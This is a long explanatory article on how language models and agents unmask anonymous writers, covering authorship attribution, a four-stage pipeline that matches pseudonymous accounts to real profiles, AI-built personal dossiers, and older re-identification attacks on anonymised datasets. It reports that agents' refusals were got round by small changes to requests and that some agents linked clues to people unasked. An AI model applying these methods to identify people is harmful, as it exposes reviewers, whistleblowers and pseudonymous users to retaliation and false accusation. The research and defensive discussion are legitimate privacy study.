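Fable 5.2 correctly identified the author of 27% of the public texts, so an attacker who believed every answer would usually be wrong. But the model also gave a confidence level, and the quarter of its answers with a confidence of 25% or more were right 87% of the time.

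For 1,000 such texts, that means about 270 right answers. If the attacker keeps only the 250 answers with higher confidence, about 217 are right and 33 are wrong. The attacker loses a fifth of the correct identifications but avoids nearly all the errors. Only 0.3% of all answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more.

This works only with some models. When Gemini 4 Argon gave an answer with at least 25% confidence, it was right 53% of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave 72% of its answers with at least that much confidence, and 7% of those were right. The 87% also depends on who wrote the texts. Precision would fall if the model recognised few of the authors, for the same reason that it falls when few targets have a match in a candidate pool.

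An attacker can also ask a model several times and compare its answers. Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on each of 1,240 Reddit comments. The model gave the same answer every time for 404 of them, and 310 of those answers were correct. Wrong answers tended to change from run to run, so an attacker could spot many of them without knowing anything about the author.

Even a confident match is weak evidence if somebody may have forged the text, because a model that can recognise a writer can sometimes imitate them. Given only a username and a forum, Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts, then tried to attribute them. For 74 of the 166 accounts that it had rated as familiar and identified from their real comments, it attributed at least one of its own imitations to the real user. The researchers didn't test whether the imitations would also fool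 people.

### Style or content

The models may be identifying authors entirely by topic rather than style. Only a few people may work on a narrow research problem, and anyone who knows the field could name them without reading the text.

Desai and colleagues tested this objection on 34 new papers that Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, had labelled as human. Given five keywords about a paper, Opus 5.5 suggested two people who work on the problem, and at least one was an author in 12% of cases. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% with the full text. The relative difference was much larger for peer reviews. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer for 2.0% of reviews from the title and abstract of the paper under review, and for 28.4% from the review itself.

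These tests rule out topic as the only clue to a reviewer's identity, but they don't isolate style. A full review contains the reviewer's opinions, favourite objections and references as well as their phrasing. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of the public reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of the others. Self-citations can't explain most of its successes, though, because only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained one.

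The models' explanations cite both subject matter and style. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote a signed review in *Nature Sustainability* from the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, an unusual specialist view about income and happiness, and British spelling with slightly non-native grammar. It attributed a new short story in *The New Yorker* to Joyce Carol Oates because of its sentence fragments, menacing speech without quotation marks, and theme. On the ICML reviews, answers that cited technical reasoning or earlier research were right more often than average, while those that discussed the review's layout were right less often, presumably because the model had no better evidence.

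Piper doubts that such explanations describe how the model reached its answer. Claude justified one correct guess by claiming that effective altruists famously love the film that Piper was reviewing, which Piper thinks is false. Desai and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 5,414 factual claims from four models' explanations of the ICML reviews, and it found support for 96% of them. But even a true fact in an explanation may have played no part in the model's guess, so removing the clues it lists may not stop the model from identifying the writer next time.

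### Rewriting, deleting and refusing

Several defences are available to a person who wants to publish something anonymously. One is to have an AI rewrite it. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite the texts twice, with the aim of hiding the author's style and keeping the meaning. Opus 5.5 then tried to name the authors:

| Texts | Named from the original | Named from the rewritten text | Share of successes lost |
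|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% | 62% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 38% |
| Public peer reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 29% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.3% | 19% |
| Research papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 10% |

This is also some of the best evidence on whether style or content identifies an author. Rewriting the texts in different words while keeping the ideas hid most of the private reviewers but hardly any of the papers' authors. Wording therefore seems to matter a lot for identifying a reviewer, whereas a paper's content can be enough to identify its authors.

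Rewriting helped least for the authors Opus 5.5 already knew well, who needed it most. For the 34 stories by authors it had rated as very familiar, Opus 5.5 named the author correctly for 32 of the originals and an average of 27.5 of the rewritten versions. The study did not test Fable 5.2, the strongest attacker, on the rewritten texts, so the table may overstate the protection against it.

Letting an AI write the whole text appears to hide the author much better. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 45.4% of the public reviews that Pangram had labelled human, 23.8% of those labelled mixed and 3.5% of those labelled AI. This wasn't a controlled experiment, because different people wrote the three groups of reviews, and those who leave the work to an AI may also be less well known.

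The drawback is that readers can often detect AI writing. In the same study, Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human-written ones. A reviewer who uses AI might break a journal's rules, and an editor might ignore a whistleblower's letter that appears to come from a chatbot.

Writers can also disguise their style by hand, which in 2012 defeated the program that searched 100,000 blogs. This is much less certain to work now, since Claude Opus 4.7 recognised Piper across fiction, school reports and teenage prose. But those changes of style were natural, and Desai and colleagues didn't test a deliberate disguise.

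Deleting old posts does not affect models already trained on them, but it could reduce what future models learn about a person, unless copies kept by others end up in the training data. No test has measured how much this would help.

The remaining defence is for developers to make their models refuse to name the author, but refusals are currently rare. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused most often, on fewer than 2% of all documents. Of the 162 answers in which Fable 5.2 declined the task or concluded that the author was anonymous, only 50 mentioned privacy or the danger of naming the wrong person.

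Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, compared with 14 through Anthropic's API. In a separate comparison on 500 comments, many of the Claude Code refusals concerned users the model had a lot of information about, so a lack of information doesn't explain all of them. The model usually cited the harm of accusing the wrong person.

Having models refuse these requests could work for now because the open-weight models in these tests are much worse at naming authors. It would stop working once someone released an open-weight model as good as Fable 5.2, because anyone could run that model without the developer's restrictions.

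### Anonymous peer review

Scientific journals and conferences usually hide reviewers' names from authors so that reviewers can criticise a paper without fear of revenge. Many also hide authors' names from reviewers to prevent favouritism, a practice called double-blind review. AI threatens both kinds of anonymity, but they need different protections.

Anonymous papers could often be traced to their authors even before language models. Hill and Provost showed in 2003 that a paper's citations alone could identify its authors 40% to 45% of the time. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested how well human researchers and language models could pick a paper's author from a few people a reviewer might suspect. The researchers were right 11% of the time and the models 42%.

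In *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, Weinberg (2026) asks what philosophers should do about this. One commenter replied that blind review already depends partly on honour, since reviewers could nearly always look up an author and often choose not to. That is a reasonable answer for authors' anonymity, because a reviewer has agreed to the rules, answers to an editor and usually has little to gain from breaking them.

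Relying on authors' restraint is a poor way to protect reviewers' anonymity, because the person with a motive to identify a reviewer is an author whose paper has just been rejected. That author can paste the review into a chatbot without the editor or the reviewer knowing. Weinberg doesn't expect academics to accept relying on such restraint. He also doubts that many more reviewers will choose to sign their names, since mostly senior and secure academics do so now.

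In the six-person set of private reviews, Opus 5.5 named the two most senior reviewers in 66% of their standard reviews and the other four in 23% of theirs. If this pattern holds more widely, junior reviewers still have some protection, but six people are too few to be sure.

Weinberg suggests that crowd-sourced reviewing or AI review could replace the current system. AI review may already be spreading without anyone having chosen it, since Pangram labelled 770 of the 1,559 public reviews in Desai and colleagues' collection as AI-written. A smaller step would be for conferences to stop publishing lists of their reviewers. Reviewers would lose the public credit, but an author with a grudge would no longer have the list that raised Fable 5.2's accuracy on the ICML reviews from 55% to 76%.

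## Matching pseudonymous accounts to people

Paraphrasing a post can hide its author's style, but it leaves the facts in place. Over several years, a person may mention a city, a former job, an allergy and a sister's wedding on the same account. A few of these facts together can identify the account holder, even though none does so alone.

### Guessing personal facts from posts

An attacker can infer facts that a person never states outright. For example, a reader can estimate the age and location of someone who writes that ice has stopped the ferry home from work again and that the school they left in 1988 is closing. Researchers use the term attribute inference for working out facts such as age, home town or job from a person's posts.

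In 2024 Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from text with high accuracy. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoProfiler, a system of AI agents that collects a pseudonymous user's public activity and extracts sensitive attributes from it. Lermen and colleagues put its accuracy at 85% to 92%. Such attributes only describe a kind of person, for example a nurse in her forties in Portland. To identify the person behind a pseudonym, Du and colleagues searched LinkedIn by hand.

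### How few facts it takes

Suppose that Marta, an invented software engineer, posts under a pseudonym on a technology forum with 89,000 active users. Her posts reveal that she lives near Leeds, used to work for a games studio and has a doctorate in earth science. Assume that one user in 200 lives near Leeds, one in 25 has worked in games and one in 200 has such a doctorate. If N is the number of users and the three shares are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the expected number of other users who fit all three facts is:

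N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ = 89,000 × 1/200 × 1/25 × 1/200 ≈ 0.09

So probably nobody else on the forum fits. On a platform with 100 million users where the three facts are just as common, about 100 others would fit. A fourth fact that applies to one user in 500, such as keeping bees, would reduce the expected number to 0.2.

The multiplication assumes that the facts are unrelated, but earth scientists cluster in certain cities and trades, so more people fit than the formula predicts. A fact also helps only if the attacker can find it both in the pseudonymous account and in a source that identifies the person. If Marta's professional profile doesn't mention bees, her posts about them don't help match her account to that profile, although they might match a photo on a beekeeping club's website.

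### From posts to a match in four stages

Lermen and colleagues built an attack that automates this kind of matching in four stages: extract, search, reason and calibrate. In one version, the attacker, who might be a stalker or a suspicious employer, knows a person's name and professional history and wants to find their pseudonymous account.

In the extraction stage, a language model summarizes each account's posts in a short profile. Marta has joked about maintaining river-forecasting code older than she is, told a newcomer how her games studio fired her team, and complained about trains into Leeds. The model turns these posts into something like "maintains old scientific software about rivers, formerly in games, lives near Leeds". It summarizes her professional page in the same way, which lists her doctorate, the studio and her current job at a flood-forecasting company.

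The search stage has to compare one person with thousands of accounts cheaply. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single one has an obvious meaning. As a simplified example, imagine three numbers that measure how much a profile concerns rivers, games and law:

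| Profile | Rivers | Games | Law | Similarity to Marta's page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta's professional page | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | |
| Marta's pseudonymous account | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| A games developer's account | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.70 |

The last column is the cosine similarity. It equals the sum of the products of the two lists' corresponding numbers, divided by the product of the lists' lengths. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction.

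In this experiment, the search produced a shortlist of the 100 most similar accounts. The right account is often on the shortlist but not at the top, because the account of a hydrologist in Leeds may match Marta's profile even better than her own account does. In the reasoning stage, a model compares the shortlisted profiles with hers and picks one or none. It could rule out the hydrologist because of a mention of 20 years at the same public agency. A more capable but more expensive model then checks only the chosen pair, which limits the cost to one candidate per person.

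In the last stage, calibration, the attacker decides which matches to accept. The checking model gives each match a confidence score, and the attacker keeps only those above a threshold. If Marta's match scores 0.93 and another person's scores 0.55, a threshold of 0.9 keeps only Marta's. To measure the precision at a given threshold, the attacker needs some test cases with known answers.

In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues replaced the confidence scores with a tournament. A model compared two proposed matches at a time and picked the more plausible one, and after 15 rounds each match had a rating like a chess player's. This works only if the attacker has many targets, since the matches compete against one another. It can also do worse than the confidence scores. In a test on film discussions, the tournament found 0.7% of users at 99% precision, while the scores found 3.1%.

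### Results on Hacker News and Reddit

The simplest attack gives an agent a profile and a search engine instead of the prepared pool. Lermen and colleagues used it to name 226 of 338 Hacker News users at 90% precision. The same agent did less well on two small groups of Reddit users. It named 13 of 25 people who posted in academic forums, with 5 wrong names, and 9 of 36 who had asked for career advice in a software engineering forum, with 1 wrong name. The researchers think the career posts revealed less because, without names and links, many of them discussed software in general terms and mentioned no employer or project.

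An agent's results are hard to analyse because nobody can tell how much the search engine contributed. The four-stage attack avoids this problem by using a fixed pool. Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners also had Hacker News accounts, removed direct identifiers from those accounts, and searched for them among about 89,000 active users:

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
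|---|---|---|
| Older matching method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search by embedding only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search, then reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

With a recall of 45.1%, the attack found the accounts of about 445 of the 987 people, and it made four or five wrong matches. The paper's analysis of pool size gives a recall of 33.0% for what appears to be the same setting, so the exact figure is uncertain. Either figure is hundreds of times the older method's recall.

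The older method adapts the attack on Netflix ratings. It checks each user against a list of 332 attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers, and gives rare ones more weight. It ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people, but its scores barely separated correct matches from wrong ones, so almost no matches remained when high precision was required. A fixed list also leaves out unexpected clues, such as old river-forecasting code, that a language model can use.

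The attack loses accuracy slowly as the pool grows. At 90% precision, it found 68.3% of people among 1,000 accounts, 63.2% among 10,000 and 55.2% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to these results:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)

Recall falls by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in the pool of accounts. The line predicts 45% recall for a million accounts and 27% for 100 million. The second figure is only a rough guess, because the pool is more than 1,000 times as large as any the researchers tested. The slow decline makes sense because each new fact about a person divides the number of people who fit, so a few extra facts can make up for a much larger pool.

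How much a person shares matters more. To measure this, the researchers used 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films both in the site's largest film forum and in smaller ones. They treated the two sets of posts as if they came from separate accounts and reduced each to a list of films, opinions and dates, with no biographical facts at all. They then grouped the users by how many of the same films appeared on both sides:

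| Films in common | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

The attack failed for most users, since nearly half had only one film in common. But it linked about half of the people who had ten in common. Almost nobody would think of opinions about ten films as identifying information, and a keen film fan can easily mention that many over a few years.

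A third experiment simulated a person leaving one account and later opening another. The researchers split 5,000 Reddit users' histories into an early and a late part, discarded the year in between, and mixed the late parts with those of 5,000 other people. At 99% precision, the attack linked the two parts for about a third of the users. These users had all written at least 100 comments on each side of the gap, so the result doesn't apply to an account opened to ask a single question.

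The models in these experiments date from around the end of 2025. Giving the same model more time to reason raised recall in the film test from 5.2% to 8.5% at 90% precision, so more capable models would probably find more people.

### People who weren't hiding

The Hacker News users in these tests had linked to their LinkedIn pages in their profiles. The researchers removed the links, but the posts still came from people who had never tried to stay anonymous. When Lermen and colleagues posted a summary online, a reader objected that such people would be less averse to sharing identifying details, and asked for a test with users who were actively hiding. That test is difficult to run because if somebody has hidden their identity well, the researchers can't check whether the attack found the right person, and trying would itself violate that person's privacy.

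Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figure may be too high for ordinary pseudonymous users. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still carry over from the test accounts, because a well-calibrated attack would more often make no guess about ordinary users, and the names it did give would still tend to be right.

This reply works only up to a point, because precision depends on the number of right guesses as well as wrong ones. At the LinkedIn test's rates, 1,000 targets would produce about 451 right matches and 5 wrong ones, a precision of 99%. If 1,000 careful people shared so little that the attack found only 50 of them but still made 5 mistakes, precision would fall to 91%. If it found only 10, precision would be 67%, and a third of the accounts it returned would belong to somebody else. Nobody has tested whether mistakes stay as rare for careful people. A thin profile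 fits more people than a detailed one, and the attack would have to detect this every time and return no match.

In most of the tests, every target also had a match in the pool, which an employer looking for secret accounts among its staff couldn't count on. Lermen and colleagues measured how much precision falls when some targets have no match, but only on the Reddit accounts they had split by date. They left the tournament out of that test, so they have no such figures for their strongest attack.

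The models may also have seen some of the test accounts in training, with the link to the owner's LinkedIn page still attached. That would inflate the results, since a truly pseudonymous account has no such link to memorize. The researchers point out that longer reasoning improved the results, which memorization alone wouldn't explain. The film test also gives some reassurance, because the models had only film opinions to work from, and few people say publicly which opinions go with which of their accounts.

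Because of these limits, 45% is a poor estimate of the risk to an average pseudonymous user. The tests are better evidence of the risk to people who post a lot under one name and have a detailed professional profile elsewhere, and there are many such people.

### Dossiers on volunteers

Paleka and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, then tested how much an agent could find out when given a person's name instead of a pseudonymous account. The subjects were volunteers who could check the answers, so the study avoids the problem of testing on people whose identity nobody can confirm.

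The agent used sources that anyone can query online. According to *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), these included social networks, public registers and commercial databases, some of which search data from past leaks. Some findings may therefore have come from old breaches as well as from inference.

Antipov reports that the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers, 89 of whom read theirs in full and filled in a questionnaire. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photos and cost about $100. The volunteers rated the dossiers' accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and about 80% found at least one fact they considered extremely hard to discover. They estimated that a typical dossier would take 30 hours of human work, which would cost about $2,160 at the $72 an hour that the study's professional investigators charged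 on average.

In a smaller, direct comparison, three of those investigators answered 88 questions about seven volunteers, using their usual tools, paid databases and AI services. They got 55% right after about four hours, at an average cost of $284 per investigation. The agent matched that score for $16. With an average budget of $70, it reached 78% and answered 15 questions that none of the investigators had managed to answer. The investigators were at a disadvantage because they could not interview anyone or visit a place, which is a large part of their job. The comparison is still fair for an attacker who works from a desk and wants to stay unnoticed.

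People were often most surprised by connections between facts. One volunteer's dossier used the dates of two relationships to show that they overlapped, which the volunteer said "reveals infidelity I thought was well hidden". Another linked a woman to her father, a colonel, although neither had written publicly about the other. A third described the disappearance of a volunteer's father, which most of the volunteer's friends didn't know about. The agent also used technical traces, such as the time zones recorded with changes to software projects, to work out where someone had been.

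爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026) reports that the agent also found an anonymous social media account that one volunteer had used for a long time. This real case supports the account-matching experiments, but it is little evidence of how often such matches happen.

Almost 97% of the volunteers found at least one mistake in their dossier. A detailed check of 20 dossiers found about 3% of the claims false and another 2% impossible to settle. At that rate, a dossier of 300 claims would contain about nine false ones, and a reader who doesn't know the person can't tell which. The agent mistook one volunteer's family cat, which had a Facebook page, for the volunteer's sister. It wrongly accused another volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career. 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false statements examined could have caused serious harm.

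The volunteers' ratings may be somewhat skewed, because about 50 of the original 140 didn't finish the questionnaire and may have reacted differently. People are also better at confirming facts about themselves than at judging how hard those facts would be for a stranger to discover. The investigators' scores are firmer evidence, but they cover only seven people.

### Separate accounts, fewer details, false details

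Splitting topics across several accounts limits the facts in each one. If Marta discussed only games and trains into Leeds in one account, and rivers in another, about 18 other users of her forum would fit both facts in the first account, instead of probably none. The film test supports this, since people with one film in common were far harder to link than people with ten.

The separation fails if the accounts share details. If Marta mentions her bees in both, an attacker could link the accounts and use all the facts in either. Opening a new account and posting as before protects even less, since the attack reconnected a third of Reddit users after a year's gap. Separate accounts also need different writing habits, because current models can sometimes recognise the same author in both. No experiment has tested people who deliberately kept their accounts apart, so it is unknown how well this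 protects a careful person.

Sharing fewer or vaguer details also helps because more people match them. If Marta wrote "the north of England" and one user in 20 lived there, ten times as many people would match as with "near Leeds", so on average about one other user would share her three facts. That is still little protection, and she would have to make the other facts vaguer too. Lermen and colleagues suggest asking whether a team of smart investigators could work out who you are from your posts. This is a good question, but people write one post at a time, and the risk comes from all their posts combined. It also doesn't cover what relatives, employers and clubs publish; the colonel's daughter, for example, wasn't protected by keeping quiet about her father.

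Some people try to mislead attackers by planting false details. 爱范儿 describes a test by Paleka and colleagues with one volunteer, who thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, changed the birth year and home town on a social media profile and altered the dates of an internship on LinkedIn. The agent compared the sources and noted in its dossier that the person seemed to be practising deliberate, mild obfuscation. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, making the agent spend 5% more of its budget on checking.

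False details worked much better in the interview transcripts that Wen and Li tested, where they halved the attackers' average success. This is probably because an interview with replaced details contains few true clues to start a search from, while a person who edits one profile leaves the true versions on other sites. Planting false details might work better for a pseudonymous account with no true profile beside it, but one volunteer is too few to tell.

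### Limits on scraping, and refusals

Platforms can make posts harder to collect. Lermen and colleagues call this the most effective short-term measure, and suggest limiting how much user data a program can request, detecting automated scraping (bulk copying by software) and restricting bulk exports. Such limits would obstruct this kind of attack because an attacker searching 89,000 accounts must first collect and summarise the posts from every account.

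Access limits would do little to protect someone an attacker has already picked out. An agent that reads one account's posts and then searches the web makes few requests to the platform and looks much like an interested reader. The limits would also not protect posts that others have already copied. Lermen and colleagues took their Reddit comments from a public archive, which would still exist if Reddit blocked every scraper. Tighter access would mainly protect future posts, and it would make the data somewhat harder to get for researchers and archivists who use it for other purposes.

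Developers could instead make models refuse to identify people. 爱范儿 reports that 42% of the volunteers thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile a person, and 14% thought they should usually help. But Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about refusals, because their attack consists of tasks that look harmless one at a time, such as summarising posts and ranking profiles. Agents sometimes refused, but small changes to the request got around this.

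A filter that looks for suspicious requests also misses cases where nobody asked for a name. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave agents tasks that combined weak clues with other evidence. The agents sometimes linked the clues to a particular person without being asked to identify anyone, and did so more often when explicitly asked.

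## Datasets made k-anonymous

A hospital releasing a table of patients can see which facts might together identify someone more easily than a person who has posted under a pseudonym for years, because every fact sits in a named column. The hospital can delete the names, decide which other columns an outsider might know, and make the values in those columns less precise until no patient stands out. The best-known rule for how much precision to remove is k-anonymity.

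### Postcode, birth date and sex

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, showed why deleting names isn't enough to make records anonymous. Many US states shared or sold hospital records that gave each patient's ZIP code (the US postcode), birth date and sex. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20, which gave the same three facts with each voter's name and address. The city had about 365,000 possible combinations of the three and only 54,805 voters, so many voters shared their combination with no other voter. Sweeney used these details to find the medical record of William Weld, a governor of the state.

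Sweeney's estimate that the three facts single out 87% of Americans is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61% for the 1990 census, which Sweeney had used, and 63% for the 2000 census. Golle couldn't fully explain the gap but suspected that the 1990 figures for ZIP codes grouped ages too coarsely. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, which lets people check their own details, now describes the finding as "at most 87 percent".

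The lower figure is easy to check roughly. A typical American under 50 is one of about 200 people in their ZIP code with the same sex and year of birth. The chance that none of the other 199 has the same birthday is (364/365)¹⁹⁹, or about 58%.

Most of the risk comes from the exact date of birth. When Golle used only the month and year, 4.2% of people were unique, and with the year alone 0.2% were.

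A person with a unique record can be identified only if some list links the same details to their name. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports a test on volunteers who had shared their DNA data for a research project. About 579 of them had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex, and Sweeney's team named 241 of those, or 42%. The research project confirmed 97% of the names, counting nicknames as matches.

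### Groups of k

Sweeney (2002) proposed *k-anonymity*, a rule for releasing such data. A table is k-anonymous if each person's row has the same quasi-identifier values as at least k − 1 other rows. Other columns, such as the diagnosis, usually stay unchanged because researchers need them.

Suppose a hospital has nine patients and wants k to be 4:

| Postcode | Birth date | Sex | Released postcode | Released birth date | Released sex | Diagnosis |
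|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40212 | 3 May 1994 | F | 40210–40219 | 1990s | hidden | Flu |
| 40215 | 19 Nov 1991 | M | 40210–40219 | 1990s | hidden | HIV |
| 40217 | 8 Jan 1998 | F | 40210–40219 | 1990s | hidden | Cancer |
| 40218 | 27 July 1996 | M | 40210–40219 | 1990s | hidden | Asthma |
| 40351 | 14 Feb 1962 | M | 40350–40359 | 1960s | hidden | Cancer |
| 40351 | 30 Sept 1967 | F | 40350–40359 | 1960s | hidden | Cancer |
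| 40354 | 2 June 1965 | M | 40350–40359 | 1960s | hidden | Cancer |
| 40358 | 11 Dec 1960 | F | 40350–40359 | 1960s | hidden | Cancer |
| 40219 | 6 April 1921 | F | row deleted | row deleted | row deleted | Diabetes |

Generalisation replaces a value with a broader one, such as a birth date with a decade or a postcode with a range, while suppression leaves the value out. The hospital suppressed the sex column because keeping it would have split each group of four into two pairs. It suppressed the last patient's whole row because nobody else in the table was born in the 1920s.

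An employer who knows a patient's postcode, birth date and sex now finds four rows that fit equally well. A guess among them will be right one time in four, and no attacker can improve on that from these columns alone. k-anonymity provides this protection, and later attacks mostly work around it.

### The same diagnosis, and two overlapping tables

A neighbour who knows that a man born in 1965 in postcode 40354 was a patient can't tell which of the last four released rows is his. But all four list cancer, so the neighbour learns his diagnosis. *ℓ-diversity*, by Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, describes this attack. It needs no computer, because k-anonymity hides which of the matching rows belongs to a person but doesn't require their diagnoses to differ.

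Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, showed what can happen when two organisations release tables about some of the same people. Suppose a second hospital in the city also publishes a 4-anonymous table. An employer knows that a worker, born in 1991 and living in 40215, went to both hospitals about the same illness. The worker's group in each table has these diagnoses:

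- first hospital: flu, HIV, cancer, asthma
- second hospital: HIV, diabetes, fracture, migraine

Only HIV is in both lists, so the employer learns the diagnosis, provided the worker visited both hospitals for the same illness. A worker who had visited the first with flu and the second with a fracture would also seem to have HIV. Each hospital followed the rule, and neither could have seen the problem without the other's table.

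The attack works because the tables list diagnoses exactly and an outsider can work out which group a person is in. Ganta and colleagues tried it on two census databases, and it exposed people's sensitive details. Some methods make the groups harder to find by replacing each person's values with the group's average. On census data, choosing the group with the closest average still found the right one about 70% of the time.

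### l-diversity and t-closeness

l-diversity repairs the case in which everyone has cancer. In its simplest form, every group must contain at least l different diagnoses. A stricter form also considers how evenly they are spread. If p is the share of a group with a given diagnosis, the group passes when:

−Σ p ln p ≥ ln l

The sum covers every diagnosis in the group. If the group has four different diagnoses with p = 1/4 each, the left side equals ln 4, so the group is 4-diverse. If all four records list cancer, the left side is 0, which equals ln 1, so the group fails for any l above 1.

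l-diversity can go wrong when a condition is rare. Suppose 1% of the people in a table have HIV. A group of 100 people in which 50 have HIV is 2-diverse, but anyone who places a person in it raises their estimate that the person has HIV from 1% to 50%. A group of 100 in which one person has HIV fails the test, because its entropy is 0.056 and 2-diversity requires at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Yet placing someone in that group reveals nothing new, since the estimate stays at 1%.

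t-closeness compares each group with the whole table instead. The mix of diagnoses in every group may differ from the overall mix by no more than a distance t. For a yes-or-no condition, the distance can simply be the difference between the two shares. With t = 0.1, the group with 50% HIV fails because its distance is 0.49, and the other group passes.

T-closeness removes some of the information researchers want. If every group has nearly the same mix of illnesses as the whole table, they can learn little from it about how illness varies with age or place. Small groups also rarely match the overall mix, so the data holder has to merge them and coarsen the other columns further. In Ganta and colleagues' tests, overlapping releases still exposed people when the tables met l-diversity or t-closeness.

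### Choosing the columns

All these rules assume that the data holder knows which columns an outsider could know. Harvard and MIT had to decide this when they published the records of 476,532 students on edX, their online course platform. *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) examined the published table, which gave each student's country, sex, year of birth and education, as well as their forum posts and grade in each of 16 courses.

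The universities' privacy experts and lawyers chose k = 5 and applied it separately to 17 sets of columns. One set was the list of courses a student had joined, and each of the others combined the student's country, sex and year of birth with their activity in one course. But an acquaintance may know about several courses, and the combined columns made 33,925 students unique. Many students had left details such as their sex blank, which makes a match less certain. Cohen counted 9,125 who would be unique even if every blank could stand for any value.

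The table also fell short of the intended level of k-anonymity. After grouping the students by their lists of courses, the staff deleted some rows for other reasons, which left 245 students with a list that nobody else in the table had.

Cohen then tested the risk on LinkedIn, where people list courses they have completed. Using a one-month subscription that cost $119.95, Cohen searched by hand for 135 students whose certificates and basic details made them unique, and matched three. The release showed that all three had also dropped or failed a course. Cohen estimated that each match was 90% to 95% likely to be right but couldn't check, because an ethics board had ruled out contacting the students.

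One response is to treat every column as a quasi-identifier, which avoids guessing what outsiders know. Cohen proved that even this can fail, because data holders want to coarsen a table as little as possible, which an attacker can exploit. Suppose a hospital groups patients in pairs and hides whether they smoke only if the two differ. A hidden entry then means that only one of the pair smokes. The attacker can write "yes" in one row and "no" in the other, and the rows no longer match. This attack, which Cohen calls downcoding, requires no outside information.

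Cohen's proof covers every method that generalises along fixed steps (city to country to continent, for example) and never coarsens more than it must. For some kinds of data, an attacker can narrow down at least three-eighths of the columns in a fixed share of the rows. A second proof shows that an attacker can recover almost the whole table, but only for rather artificial data. Cohen didn't test real anonymisation software, and none of the packages Cohen reviewed appears to guarantee minimal coarsening. The proofs show that k-anonymity can't guarantee privacy by itself, but they don't show that an ordinary hospital table is easy to reverse.

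### Netflix and the problem of many columns

Some datasets have too many columns to coarsen. In 2006 Netflix published film ratings from some of its subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. The company replaced names with numbers but kept each rating and its date. Each film is in effect a column, and any film could be a quasi-identifier for somebody who has discussed it in public.

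In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov published an attack that started with a few ratings a person had posted on the film site IMDb. Their program scored every Netflix record by how well it matched those ratings, allowing for small differences in stars and dates. Films that few people had rated counted for more because they narrowed down the candidates further. The program accepted the best record only if its score was clearly ahead of the next. For example, it might accept a score of 9 when the runner-up had 3, but make no guess when the runner-up had 8.8.

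Netflix hadn't made the ratings k-anonymous, and doing so would have left them nearly useless. With k = 5, every subscriber would need four others with an identical history, so Netflix would have had to delete nearly everything except the ratings that each group of five had in common.

### How likely a match is to be right

Netflix released data on fewer than 10% of its subscribers. Data holders often argue that partial releases protect people, because someone left out of the release might fit the same record. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye tested that argument in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (2019). They imagine an insurer that publishes records of 1,000 of its 100,000 customers. An employer finds one record that fits an employee, and the insurer replies that it could belong to any of the other 99,000.

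Their model learns from the released sample how common each value is and how values go together. It then estimates p, the chance that a random person has exactly the details in question. In a population of n people, the chance that nobody else shares them is:

ξ = (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance that a match is correct is higher, because an attacker who picks between two people with the same details is still right half the time:

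κ = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / (np)

The model estimates a 58% chance that Weld was unique on those three facts (ξ) and a 77% chance that Sweeney's match was correct (κ). If the record had also given his number of children, five, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%. With 15 such facts, the model estimates that 99.98% of people in Massachusetts would be unique.

The model's estimates were accurate. When it rated a record in US census data as more than 95% likely to be unique, it was wrong about 5% of the time. It assumes that the released records are a random sample, which the patients of a single hospital are not. Still, the insurer can no longer cite missing records as proof that a match is doubtful, since an employer could calculate how likely the match is to be correct.

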